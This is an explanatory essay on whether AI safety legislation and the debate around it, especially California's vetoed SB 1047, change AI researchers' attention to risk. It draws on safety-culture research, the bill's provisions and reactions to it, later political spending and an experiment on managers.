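# Do AI safety laws and the debates about them make researchers think about risk?

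## What the claim says and what would count as evidence

AI safety laws and bills require AI developers to look for serious hazards in their systems and guard against them. The hazards range from faults in everyday products to existential risks, which threaten human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Many of these bills never become law, but some of their supporters hold that even a failed bill does good, because the debate over it makes researchers and engineers consider the dangers of their work. California state senator Scott Wiener made a similar claim after the governor vetoed his AI safety bill in 2024.

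The claim has a strong form and a weak form. In the strong form, debate alone makes the researchers who follow it more alert to danger, even if the bill fails. In the weak form, debate helps only if something more durable follows, such as enforceable rules, money for safety work or legal protection for people who report problems. Legislators have reason to care which is true, because a bill with no prospect of passing is worth introducing if the strong form holds, but even a well-publicized one may have little lasting effect if only the weak form does.

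If the strong form is true, we would expect researchers to change even where no law passed, and the change to outlast the news coverage. If the weak form is true, we would expect change mostly where rules, money or protection arrived, and expect it to fade elsewhere.

### Safety culture and its origin at Chernobyl

People who make the claim usually hope for a change in safety culture, the shared habits and priorities that determine how much weight an organisation's members give to safety when it competes with speed or cost. Advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) introduced the term in 1986 in their first report on the Chernobyl accident. They defined it in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991) as the "assembly of characteristics and attitudes" in organisations and individuals which ensures that nuclear plant safety issues, ahead of every other priority, "receive the attention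 warranted by their significance".

The IAEA's advisers needed the term because broken equipment and broken rules did not fully explain the accident. The Chernobyl staff could not bring the reactor to the 700 megawatts of thermal power that their test plan prescribed, so they changed the plan on the spot and ran the test at 200. The control rods had a design fault that could add to the reaction at the moment of shutdown. Staff at another plant, Ignalina, discovered the fault in 1983, but nobody corrected it or followed up the warning. In 1986 the advisers relied heavily on the Soviet account, which blamed the operators. By 1992 they had learned more about the design and traced the accident to a deficient safety culture throughout the Soviet organisations that designed, ran and regulated reactors, though they still thought the operators' decisions very poor.

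The IAEA group noted in its 1992 review that Soviet regulations already seem to have included many of the requirements of a safety culture, but nobody enforced them. Even so, the IAEA advisers' 1991 definition makes legislation the national basis for safety culture. They wrote that attention to safety becomes an everyday concern where regulators have enough staff, money and power to back the legislation. This is the weak form of the claim, and the advisers offered it as expert judgement, without a test. They added that good practice is not enough if people carry it out mechanically.

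The agency has since widened the definition beyond nuclear plants, and some researchers want to apply it to AI. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes calls for auditors to routinely examine the safety culture of advanced AI developers.

### How to measure it, and how each measure misleads

Most studies measure safety climate, a snapshot of safety culture taken by asking staff in a questionnaire how their workplace treats safety. Climate can change within weeks, after an accident or a change of manager, while the underlying habits and assumptions stay the same. If AI researchers report more worry in the month after a legislative hearing, the climate has changed, but finding out whether the culture has changed too would take later and slower research.

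Questionnaires are cheap and reach many people, but respondents may describe the workplace they believe they have. The IAEA advisers predicted that everyone in the nuclear industry would read their account of a good safety culture and reply that they already did all this. Rolfsen (2017), in *Organisational and methodical results from a large scale assessment of safety culture*, compared questionnaire answers with interviews at a rail administration, found that they differed, and concluded that questionnaires alone are not enough.

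In a more troubling case, members of a Royal Netherlands Air Force helicopter squadron filled in a safety culture survey in 2013, a few weeks before one of the squadron's helicopters struck a light post with its rotor while taxiing. For each of 28 items, they chose which of five descriptions best matched their workplace. The researchers shuffled the descriptions and worded them neutrally so that no answer would look like the right one. *‘Ladder’-based safety culture assessments inversely predict safety outcomes* (Boskeljon-Horst, Sillem and Dekker, 2022) compares the answers with the findings of a separate accident committee. According to its members' answers, the squadron was very mature in balancing safety against the mission and in its approach to breaking rules, but the committee named both among the causes of the accident.

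Antonsen, in *Assessing Safety Culture*, had earlier compared a 2003 survey on the Norwegian oil and gas platform Snorre Alpha with two investigations of a serious gas incident there in 2004. According to Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues, the survey was again misleading. But both comparisons begin with an accident. A squadron that scores well and then flies safely leaves no inquiry to compare with its answers, so these cases show that a good score can be badly wrong but not how often. "Predict" is also a strong word for a result from one squadron in which 31 of 76 people replied. The National Academies, which advise the United States government on science, are more hopeful. They recommend that operators and contractors assess their safety cultures regularly, because the results may give earlier warning than incident rates.

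Interviews let an assessor press for details. The IAEA advisers suggested asking whether staff follow procedures when a quicker method exists, and whether managers can name a change that came out of a safety review. For research organisations, they suggested asking whether scientists state the limits of their results and report any likely misuse of them, questions that would suit an AI laboratory with little change. The agency's own assessors combine interviews with site visits and document reviews, as Scholefield and colleagues describe. However, interviews reach few people, staff may guard their words in front of an outsider, and the findings depend heavily on the interviewer's judgement.

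Counts of reported concerns and near misses (events that could have caused harm but did not) are hard to interpret, although they look more objective. If reports rise from twenty to forty, the danger may have doubled, or it may be unchanged and staff may be reporting more of it. Regulators in England have used reporting rates to judge the relative safety of hospitals, according to *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?*, yet under-reporting is a worldwide phenomenon according to *Experiences and Perceptions of Registered Nurses Who Work in Acute Care*, a review of research on nurses. In *From Safety Culture Assessment to Organisational Priorities*, a study of surgical departments, favourable ratings of safety went together with low reporting, and experienced staff were more likely to have reported an incident, perhaps because they are better at recognising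 one. Among the nurses in *Patient Safety Culture and Its Work-Related Predictors Among Hemodialysis Nurses*, those who had reported nothing had higher odds of rating the safety culture well than those who had reported more than 21 events. The figures don't show whether the nurses who reported the most worked in more dangerous wards or looked harder for problems.

Comparing reports of minor incidents with serious injuries helps, because serious injuries are harder to hide. If near-miss reports rise while serious injuries stay level or fall, more candid reporting is the more likely explanation.

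### Four levels of change

Any of these measures can mislead, so it helps to ask whether the change is in attention, attitude, practice or outcome. A graduate student might leave a flask of solvent heating on a hotplate overnight, as everyone in the group does. Attention changes when the student notices that the vapour could catch fire with nobody in the room. Attitude changes when the student judges this important enough to be worth losing a night's work, since many people notice a hazard without caring about it. Practice changes when the student stops leaving the flask unattended, or fits a device that cuts the power if the temperature climbs. The outcome changes if the laboratory then has fewer or milder fires.

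No step guarantees the next. Researchers can also change their practice without changing their attitude, as when a student installs a safety cut-off because an inspector checks for it, then bypasses it on a busy night.

Outcome matters most and is the hardest to observe. Suppose the laboratory has a 2 per cent chance of a serious fire each year. Its chance of going ten years without one is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82 per cent. If better habits halve the yearly risk, that chance rises to 0.99¹⁰, or about 90 per cent. A decade without a serious fire is therefore very weak evidence that the habits improved. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), which applies the study of past disasters to AI, makes the general point that although an accident proves a failure, a lack of accidents does not prove safety. For the catastrophic harms that many AI bills address, nobody knows the yearly risk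 and the record is short. Nearly all the evidence on AI researchers concerns attention, attitude and practice.

### How a bill could reach a researcher

A bill has several routes to a researcher's desk, and some of them open before any vote.

A bill can attract publicity without becoming law. Newspapers cover a hearing, a researcher reads that respected colleagues disagree about the danger of the systems they all build, and the subject comes up at lunch. By then the researcher may be paying more attention to risk, but their attitude toward it will change only if they learn something about the hazard or about what other people expect.

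In the 1990s the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that law has an expressive function, meaning that apart from threatening penalties, it publicly states what a society values and can shift social norms by doing so. Littering rules are a standard example, since many people obey them though hardly anyone enforces them. Richard McAdams later proposed that this happens because people want others' approval but often misjudge what others approve of. Elected legislators have good reason to know, so people can infer from a new law that opinion has moved. This reasoning fits laws that pass, but a vetoed bill is harder to interpret, because a researcher can infer both that most legislators wanted the rule and that the governor had good grounds to stop it.

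An expected law can affect researchers through regulatory threat, which is the expectation that the law will come unless an industry or profession acts first. A company that foresees a law may hire safety staff and start new tests early, or turn to self-regulation (rules that an industry or profession sets and enforces for itself) in the hope of making the law unnecessary. Researchers then face new procedures even though no legislature has voted. Kroll and colleagues describe a long dispute between defenders of self-regulation, who think that a risky industry has an interest in keeping public trust and its own autonomy, and critics, who see it as a way to delay or weaken oversight. If the new procedures disappear once the bill fails, that is some evidence that they were a response to the threat.

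Only someone with authority, such as a legislature, employer, funder or conference, can require researchers to write down the risks of their work. To do this honestly, researchers have to imagine how the work could go wrong. Colleagues can then dispute what they wrote, and managers can no longer claim they didn't know about the risks. This doesn't work when a specialist writes the risks down after the work is finished. Kroll and colleagues argue that documentation helps only where people use it to work through design choices and decisions about release, and they point out that little research has examined whether it makes AI systems safer.

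Whistleblower protection, a legal bar on punishing workers who report dangers or violations, mostly concerns researchers who have already noticed a hazard and think it serious. It makes speaking up less risky for them, but it doesn't oblige anyone to listen. In 1986, a few engineers repeatedly warned against launching the space shuttle Challenger in the cold, but Kroll and colleagues recount how pressure at NASA and its contractor kept those warnings from stopping the launch.

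Funding and jobs have a slower effect. A budget for safety research creates posts, students train for them, and people who look for hazards end up working alongside those who build the systems. Kroll and colleagues observe that leading AI developers can choose their employer, and that some move according to how seriously they think a firm takes safety. Such moves can raise average concern at one company and lower it at another without anyone changing their mind.

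### How it could backfire

The same publicity can also make researchers less willing to consider or discuss risks. A researcher who hears a politician call their work a menace may put their effort into rebutting the claim, and someone who has publicly argued that a hazard is imaginary will find it awkward to look for it. Once colleagues have taken sides on a bill, some will keep a concern about a technical danger to themselves because raising it would sound like an endorsement of the bill.

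Debate can also direct attention to the wrong hazard. Kroll and colleagues think the debate about existential risk distracts from the harms that arise when real institutions use current systems. Researchers who work on existential risk would say the same about a focus on current harms. A rise in "concern about AI" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which danger people have in mind.

One risk of laws that do pass is that responsibility moves to a compliance office. The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how American employers responded to anti-discrimination law. The law's demands were vague, and many employers created visible structures, such as special offices and written policies, that signalled obedience but could leave daily conduct much the same. Edelman called this symbolic compliance. It is close to paper compliance, which means producing the documents a rule requires without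 changing the work the rule was meant to change. In an AI company, a well-staffed team might take over writing the risk documents, so that researchers think about risk less than before. Kroll and colleagues cite Edelman's work and add that a mass of irrelevant paperwork can be worse than none, because it hides the decisions that matter.

Kroll and colleagues also raise a more basic objection to the hope of changing culture by law or argument. They follow the sociologist Susan Silbey in warning that engineers tend to treat culture as something they can install, like an operating system. They argue that culture makes safe action possible but does not carry it out. For example, culture allows a junior pilot to override a senior one, but whether the override holds depends on whether the organisation has already decided to accept a short-term loss to avoid a catastrophe. Events at the rail administration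 fit this account. After the first assessment, managers put great effort into remedies, but Rolfsen judged that these suffered from much the same organisational shortcomings they were meant to fix.

The objection counts more against the strong form of the claim, because a public argument does not change who can halt a project or what they risk by doing so. It does not refute the weak form. Kroll and colleagues ask for outside incentives that protect people who raise concerns and penalise ignoring a documented hazard. They accept that a firm can bind itself when doing so serves its interests. Large internet companies, for instance, set a limit on unreliability in advance and delay new features when a service exceeds it, because outages lose them money. But Kroll and colleagues draw their evidence mainly from disasters, which cannot show how often similar organisations under similar pressure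 avoided one.

### Separating a law's effect from other causes

Even a clear change in researchers' attention or practice would not show that a bill caused it. Accidents and new products often prompt bills, so all three tend to arrive together. Scholefield and colleagues note that the launch of ChatGPT in 2022 raised awareness of what advanced AI could do and of its risks, and led to an unprecedented wave of policy. Researchers who tried the product might have grown more worried over the next two years even without a bill. Anyone who surveyed them before and after a bill would credit the bill with the whole change.

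Accident counts can also mislead. Legislators often act after an unusually bad year, and accidents tend to return to their usual level afterward whatever the law does. A new reporting duty can also raise the number of recorded incidents as soon as it takes effect.

A comparison group removes some of the influence of other events. If the share of researchers who rank safety as important goes from A₀ to A₁ where a law applies, and from B₀ to B₁ among similar researchers elsewhere, the law's estimated effect is (A₁ − A₀) − (B₁ − B₀). The subtraction cancels changes common to both groups. In an invented example, the share rises from 40 to 55 per cent where the law applies and from 40 to 52 per cent elsewhere. The estimated effect is then 3 percentage points, whereas a simple before-and-after comparison would give 15.

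The subtraction is sound only if the two groups would otherwise have moved in parallel and the law did not affect the comparison group. Legal duties and protections mostly stop at a border, so the second condition is often a reasonable assumption when the question is what a rule did. It is less reasonable for debate, because news crosses borders. A researcher in London reads the same articles about a Californian bill as a researcher in San Francisco, so subtracting the change in London from the change in San Francisco removes part of the effect that the strong form predicts. Better evidence on debate alone would come from an experiment that presents the arguments to a randomly chosen group of researchers and not to others, or from a bill that people debate for months and that then fails.

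## California's vetoed AI safety bill of 2024

California's Senate Bill 1047 was meant to prevent catastrophes involving the most expensive AI models. Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024, the legislature passed it in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. AI researchers argued about the bill in public for months, but it never became law, so it is the best available test of whether debate alone leads researchers to think about risk.

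The bill is still an imperfect test. Until the veto, AI companies had good reason to expect a law, so they may have been responding to the threat of regulation rather than to the arguments. The period without a law was also short, because Newsom signed a narrower successor, SB 53, in 2025. Economic Security Project, an advocacy group whose affiliate co-sponsored both bills, reports that SB 53 came out of recommendations from a group of AI experts Newsom convened after the veto.

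### What it would have required, and of whom

The bill applied only to very large models. The version that reached the governor, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), defined a "covered model" as one that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and more than $100 million to train. A company that further trained someone else's covered model came under the bill only if it spent more than $10 million doing so. Russell, Yu, Hinton and colleagues (2024) noted in their *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics* that no model then in existence was large enough to qualify.

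The bill was meant to prevent "critical harms". These included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that killed many people or did at least $500 million of damage. They also included harm on the same scale from a model that, with little human supervision, did something that would be a crime if a person did it.

Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, build the means to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol would have had to explain how the developer would test for critical harms and when it would order a shutdown. Before releasing the model, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause such harms, record the tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and add reasonable safeguards. It could not have released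 a model that still posed an unreasonable risk. From 2026, an independent auditor would have checked compliance every year. A senior executive would also have had to sign an annual statement assessing, among other things, the risk that the protocol was not good enough.

The bill would have let California's attorney general sue companies that broke these rules. If a violation caused injury, damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30 per cent for later violations. For a model that just met the threshold, those limits would have been $10 million and $30 million.

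The testing duty would have required somebody at each company to consider and write down how a model might contribute to mass deaths. The whistleblower protection would have applied to more people, because it covered employees who told the state about an unreasonable risk of critical harm from any model, including models below the threshold, even if their employer had broken no law. Companies would also have had to run an anonymous internal channel for concerns and send monthly updates on the investigation to anyone who used it.

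### From introduction to veto

Wiener introduced the bill on 7 February 2024. The Senate passed an early version by 32 votes to 1 (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2024). LegiScan's *Bill Texts* lists ten amended versions between March and August. In the August amendments, legislators removed a proposed regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and a rule that companies certify their compliance under penalty of perjury (CalMatters, *SB 1047*). The Assembly passed the bill on 28 August, and the Senate approved the final text the next day. The bill reached Newsom on 9 September, and he vetoed it on 29 September.

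In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but he objected to the bill's method. He argued that a rule based on a model's size and cost could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also argued that the bill ignored whether a company was using its system in a high-risk setting. Researchers therefore got a mixed signal, because the governor took the danger seriously but thought the bill a poor remedy.

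Newsom also wrote that the bill had "magnified the conversation" about threats from AI, and there is plenty of evidence that it did. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, he told a technology conference that the bill had "created its own weather system". More than 125 actors, producers and musicians signed a letter in favour, and an industry group, the Chamber of Progress, released an AI-generated rock song calling for a veto. AI researchers in California almost certainly knew about the bill, but they could have followed the political fight without noticing hazards in their own work.

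### The researchers in favour

The computer scientists Stuart Russell, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were among about 80 academics and students who signed the letter from Russell and colleagues. The signers disagreed about which risks were most worrying, but they agreed that competition discouraged safety testing. Leading developers had already promised to test their models for severe risks, but they were under heavy pressure to release quickly, and any company that kept its promises would lose ground to one that didn't. The signers argued that legal liability would put all of them under the same pressure to keep their promises.

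The signers wrote that the bill "might cause AI developers to think more carefully about releasing models", and added that this would be no bad thing. This is the weak form of the claim, because they expected the extra care to come from liability and not from the debate over the bill. They also responded to the worry that liability would stop useful releases, arguing that if a company holds back a model because it might have to pay for a catastrophe, the company itself must think the risk of catastrophe is too high. This follows only if the company trusts the courts to judge correctly. A company might also hold back because it expects a long and expensive lawsuit over a harm it did not cause.

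*All Eyes on Sacramento* (Kohler, 2024) describes Bengio's view that the bill was a "bare minimum". Bengio liked that it let companies design their own tests. He worried more than many colleagues did about open models, whose trained parameters (weights) anyone can download, because nobody can recall a model after its release. Hinton, who had left Google the year before, said in a comment published by Wiener's office that he wanted "legislation with real teeth".

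### The researchers against

Stoica, Gonzalez, Zaharia and colleagues' *Open Letter: Please Veto Senate Bill 1047* (2024) urged Newsom to veto the bill and carried 228 names, including a few duplicates. Most signatories were founders, executives and investors, but they also included well-known researchers such as Ion Stoica of Berkeley, Surya Ganguli of Stanford and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who signed as a professor at New York University.

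Their most common worry was about open models. University researchers can't afford to train frontier models, so they depend on the ones that companies give away. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford argued, in Kohler's account, that nobody would build on a model if its original developer might have to switch it off. The AI Alliance's *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047*, which a group of companies and universities issued about an early version, added that a developer can't shut down copies that other people have downloaded. Legislators largely met this objection by limiting the shutdown duty to models that the developer controls. They did less about the risk that companies facing liability would stop publishing weights. Joseph Gonzalez of Berkeley told Newsom that this would harm AI research, including safety research. Russell and colleagues accepted that some companies might keep their weights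 private, and thought they should do so where the risks were real and unreasonable.

Other opponents would not have accepted that more worry about catastrophe meant better thinking about risk. They saw such worry as a distraction or a help to the largest firms. Context Fund's *Impacts Analysis of California's SB 1047*, a collection of statements by critics of the bill, includes LeCun's advice that policymakers should ignore "fringe AI doomers". It also includes a complaint by Andrew Ng, a former head of the Google Brain laboratory, that talk of AI causing human extinction had little basis in reality. Ben Recht of Berkeley thought the bill would mainly strengthen companies that were already rich.

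Kenneth Stanley, an AI researcher and former professor, feared that researchers might "feel unsafe trying out ideas" because the law could hold them responsible merely for trying to train a model, and that this would drive research out of California. He was commenting on an early version of the bill. The final version placed the duties and penalties on whoever trained a covered model, so they would not have applied to a professor or doctoral student without $100 million to spend on computing. At the few companies that could spend that much, managers might still have restricted experiments to protect the firm.

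Stanley's fear matters even if he overestimated the bill's reach, because people act on what they believe a law says. It also shows why a change in behaviour can be hard to interpret. A researcher may drop an experiment after considering that it could produce something dangerous, or only because a lawyer might object, and an outsider would see caution in both cases.

Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, predicted in a comment on the veto letter that the bill would freeze safety work in its current state. He argued that the safest legal strategy would be to copy everyone else, and that anyone who tried a new approach would risk a lawsuit. The bill's text gives this some support, because courts would have had to consider whether a company's protocol was worse or better than those of comparable developers. But they would also have had to consider how rigorously the company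 had investigated its risks, which would have rewarded a firm that did more than its rivals.

### Did the bill force laboratories to be specific?

On the day of the veto, Senator Scott Wiener claimed in his office's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, that the debate had "dramatically advanced the issue of AI safety on the international stage". He said it had also led campaigners from Hollywood, women's groups and youth organisations to speak out, and that the large AI laboratories "were forced to get specific" about how they could protect the public. Of these claims, only the one about laboratories concerns people who build AI.

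Anthropic and OpenAI had both published safety frameworks in 2023, before the bill was introduced. In these documents, frontier developers (companies that train the most capable general-purpose models) state which severe risks they test for and what they will do if they find them. Anthropic (2024) listed several of these frameworks in a letter to the Assembly in July 2024. At a summit in Seoul that May, three months after the bill was introduced, sixteen companies promised to publish such frameworks. The prospect of a Californian law may have encouraged them. But Kohler and Klaus (2024), in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*, point out that many companies had already made voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023, so the companies were moving in this direction anyway.

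The bill did lead companies to detail what kind of law they would accept. In its July letter, Anthropic refused to support the bill as it stood but offered to support it if legislators made a long list of changes, some of which they made.

| What Anthropic asked for in July | Did the final bill include it? |
|---|---|
| Abolish the planned Frontier Model Division | Yes, though another state agency took over some of its powers |
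| Limit the state's power to act before any harm occurs | Partly; the attorney general could still ask a court for an injunction |
| Let courts weigh the quality of a company's protocol after a catastrophe | Yes |
| Drop a rule on uniform pricing for computing power and AI models | Yes |
| Drop identity checks on customers who rent very large amounts of computing power | No |
| Allow 15 days to report a safety incident | No; the limit stayed at 72 hours |
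| Limit whistleblower protection to false statements and breaches of the company's own protocol | No |

On 21 August Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom that the new version's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but said it was not certain. This is the best-documented change of position in the debate over the bill, and Anthropic attributed it to improvements in the bill. Its view of the danger was much the same in both letters, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already testified to the United States Senate about catastrophic risks in July 2023. The letters therefore show Anthropic negotiating over the bill's wording, and there is no sign in them that the debate made anyone there more worried.

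Some of what Anthropic told legislators supports Wiener. The company said that its leaders had spent months drafting its safety framework and still discovered many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product. It also explained that a training run can last for months, so a company cannot fully describe every later test in advance. Such admissions can help outsiders understand how safety testing works in practice, but Anthropic's staff already knew these things.

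Meta, Microsoft and Google sent legislators long letters against the bill, but The Markup (2024) found that the companies wrote little about its whistleblower protections. Those provisions most directly affected a researcher who had noticed a danger and was deciding whether to report it.

### Employees who disagreed with their employers

In September 2024, while the bill was on Newsom's desk, around 120 current and former employees of leading AI companies urged him to sign it, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill*. They said that the most powerful models "may soon pose severe risks", such as wider access to biological weapons, and that companies could feasibly test for these risks. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, so some signers were publicly contradicting their employers.

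Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* reports 113 signatures and cites the San Francisco Standard's finding that 37 of the signers were current employees of companies that opposed the bill: 19 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and three at Meta. This breakdown relies on one newspaper's reading of the list, and the true number may be higher because some people signed anonymously.

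Even so, the signers were a small part of the workforce. OpenAI had more than 1,000 employees by then, so its 15 signers made up less than 1.5 per cent. Google DeepMind was at least as large, so its 19 signers made up less than 2 per cent. Meta employed about 70,000 people, but most had nothing to do with frontier AI, so a percentage for its three signers would mean little.

These percentages give only a minimum for employees' support, because many who agreed with the statement may have kept quiet. Opposing an employer in public is risky, especially for OpenAI's staff. Until a public outcry earlier that year, the company had made departing employees promise not to criticise it or risk losing equity they had already earned. The veto letter's signers included three people who gave their employer as Meta, one at OpenAI and one at Google. The 37-to-five split isn't a reliable measure of staff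 opinion, because employees who opposed the bill could leave the lobbying to their companies.

The bill almost certainly didn't change the minds of the best-known signers. Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. Jan Leike had helped lead an OpenAI team that looked for ways to control AI systems much more capable than people. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in 2016. Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, both formerly of OpenAI, had signed the open letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence" in June 2024. This was four months after Wiener introduced his bill, but the letter was addressed to AI companies and called for them to be more open about risks.

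Much less is known about the other signers. A junior engineer at Google DeepMind may have worried about biological weapons for years, or may have first thought about them when a colleague passed the statement around. The statement doesn't show which, because it records only what people were willing to say on one day in September.

Still, the bill gave these employees an occasion to speak, which could itself have influenced their colleagues. An OpenAI engineer who assumed that only outsiders worried about catastrophe could now read the names of coworkers who shared that worry, which might have made it easier to raise a concern at work. This is the most plausible way the debate could have changed researchers' attitudes without a law, but nobody seems to have checked whether it happened.

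### Hardened camps

The debate arguably also did harm. Fortune (2024) called the bill "a flashpoint", and its opponents included some AI leaders who had earlier called for regulation. Newsom told the Los Angeles Times that it had "divided so many folks". In comments on the veto letter, one signer asked him to ignore "these doomsayers", and several others called the bill an attempt by large companies to shut out competitors. A researcher who had endorsed that view would have found it awkward to tell colleagues a month later that a new model's knowledge of biology was alarming.

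Anthropic warned Newsom that one of the worst things that could happen to the study of catastrophic risk was for people to associate it with burdensome or illogical rules. The company thought that the bill's supporters had underrated this problem until very late, which partly explained why the opposition was so strong.

Concessions did not satisfy all the critics. The AI Alliance had asked for changes to protect open models, and legislators made some, but it still called for a veto in a later statement. It had grounds to remain opposed, because it had also asked for explicit exceptions for open models throughout the bill and did not get them, though its position may also have hardened.

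The evidence of polarisation has the same weakness as the evidence of progress. Nobody measured how far apart researchers were in January 2024, so we can't tell how much further apart they were by October. Ng's complaint about extinction was a response to a 2023 public statement on AI risk, which had already divided researchers before Wiener wrote his bill. Kohler and Klaus describe the debate as "exposing rifts", which suggests that the rifts already existed. They also thought that the two sides mostly shared the same aims but disagreed about how likely and how near the various harms were.

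### Money after the veto

The fight over AI regulation then moved into elections. In August 2025 Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz backed a new network of super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on American elections. Fortune (2025) reported that the network, Leading the Future, started with $100 million to support politicians friendly to the AI industry and oppose those who might hold it back. Together with affiliated groups, it raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, according to NOTUS. According to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026), its aims included blocking state AI rules and punishing the legislators who promoted them.

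Supporters of regulation raised money too. Both sides spent heavily on a Democratic primary in New York in June 2026, in which one candidate was Alex Bores, a state legislator who had written an AI bill. Fortune (2026) reports total spending of $27 million. Groups that favoured AI safety, including one backed by Anthropic, spent $19 million to help Bores, and Leading the Future spent $8 million against him. He lost. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of an analysis by The Intercept, gives a lower total of $21.3 million. It also reports that Bores thought the spending had drawn more attention to AI as an issue, much as Wiener had said of the debate over his vetoed bill.

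White (2026) calculated in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that AI and cryptocurrency super PACs together spent $250 million on the 2026 elections, and that most of their spending in competitive races went to candidates who lost. Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs supported also lost.

The evidence that this spending was a backlash against SB 1047 is weak. Leading the Future appeared eleven months after the veto, by which time other states had their own AI bills and the industry had many reasons to want sympathetic politicians in office. The spending is also evidence about investors, executives and companies. It may have made AI safety a more partisan subject for their employees, but campaign accounts are not enough to establish whether it did.

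### Did anyone say that it changed them?

There is very little evidence of the most direct kind, which would be a researcher saying that the bill had changed their mind about a danger or changed how they worked. In the letters, statements and comments described above, nobody reports becoming more worried about a hazard because of the bill, running a test they would otherwise have skipped, or abandoning a project as too dangerous. Nor does anyone report becoming less willing to consider such things.

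One person did report a change in practice. Jeffrey Quesnelle, the founder of Nous Research, which works on open models, told Newsom that the company had begun moving its offices out of California in response to the bill. The bill could still have become law at the time, so this is an example of a company responding to the threat of regulation. The move had nothing to do with safety, since the same people could do the same research in another state.

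Researchers' silence about whether the bill changed their thinking is weaker evidence that it had no effect than it looks. People sign open letters to declare a firm view, so someone who is still reconsidering has no reason to sign one for or against the bill. Few scientists would announce that a state senator had made them think again, and some might not know where a new worry came from. If the debate led a few hundred engineers to spend an extra afternoon considering how someone could misuse their model, the public records would not show it.

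To detect a change like that, someone would have had to survey the same researchers before February 2024, during the debate, and some months after the veto, asking both what they did at work and what they thought of the bill. The closest thing to this is a University College London survey of AI researchers that happened to be under way while the legislature was considering the bill.

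## What surveys and an experiment show about attitudes

The University College London team questioned researchers only once, so its survey can describe their worries but can't show whether the bill changed them. An experiment can test the effect of news about regulation by giving it to some people at random. *Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns* (Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues, 2024) reports such an experiment on more than a thousand managers in the United States. Managers aren't AI researchers, but this is one of the few direct tests of whether hearing about regulation makes people take risk more seriously.

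### An experiment on American managers

The experiment took place online in August 2019. *How Would AI Regulation Change Firms' Behavior?* (2019), an earlier draft by the same four researchers (Lee, Larsen and colleagues), contains the most detailed results. The 1,245 participants worked at healthcare, retail or transport businesses with at least 50 employees. All of them read a paragraph about the benefits that early adopters of AI were starting to see, and then a second, randomly assigned paragraph.

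The control group's second paragraph did not mention regulation. It was about the need to consider business strategy, transparency, bias, safety and privacy when adopting AI. The other managers read one of four messages about actual or possible regulation:

- The Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill introduced in Congress that April, would require firms to disclose how they built their AI systems and to report the systems' effects on safety, bias and privacy to a government agency.
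- The regulator of the manager's own industry had plans for AI. Healthcare managers read that the Food and Drug Administration aimed to approve AI products before they went on sale. Retail managers read about hearings at the Federal Trade Commission that would probably lead to new disclosure duties. Transport managers read that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration preferred voluntary guidance and wanted to remove barriers to self-driving vehicles.
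- Under existing law, people could already sue firms that used AI negligently or discriminated when hiring.
- The California Consumer Privacy Act, due to take effect in January 2020, would make firms disclose how they use personal data.

The managers then rated the importance of five issues, including safety and layoffs. They also estimated how many business processes they would apply AI to over the next year, and divided an imaginary AI budget among six kinds of spending.

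All four messages led managers to give more importance to safety and accidents, but none clearly raised their concern about layoffs and other labour issues. All four also lowered the number of processes in which managers planned to use AI, though chance could explain the fall among those who read about their own regulator. The table gives each message's estimated effect compared with the control group, with 95 per cent confidence intervals (1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate) in brackets.

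| What managers read about | Importance of safety | Number of processes using AI | Share of AI budget for strategy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A general AI bill | +0.24 (0.07 to 0.41) | −0.55 (−1.06 to −0.04) | +3.0 (0.6 to 5.4) |
| Their industry's regulator | +0.30 (0.11 to 0.49) | −0.39 (−0.87 to 0.10) | +2.2 (−0.1 to 4.6) |
| Existing law | +0.25 (0.05 to 0.45) | −0.62 (−1.10 to −0.14) | +2.7 (0.0 to 5.5) |
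| A privacy law | +0.19 (0.01 to 0.38) | −0.44 (−0.83 to −0.06) | +0.4 (−2.0 to 2.8) |

The safety figures come from an ordered probit, a statistical model that treats the five possible answers as successive ranges on a continuous scale. One unit on that scale is the standard deviation of the differences between managers that the model can't explain. If half of managers would normally rate safety above a certain level, about 58 to 62 per cent would do so after reading one of the messages. This change is modest, but the control paragraph had also reminded people of safety, so the comparison was fairly strict.

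Planned adoption fell by between 11 and 18 per cent of the average of 3.4 processes. For labour issues, all four estimates were slightly above zero, but the intervals were wide enough to include no effect or a modest rise. The researchers suggest, in a Brookings summary of the published paper (*How does information about AI regulation affect managers’ choices?*), that managers responded most consistently on safety because accidents are concrete and easier to measure than bias or a lack of transparency.

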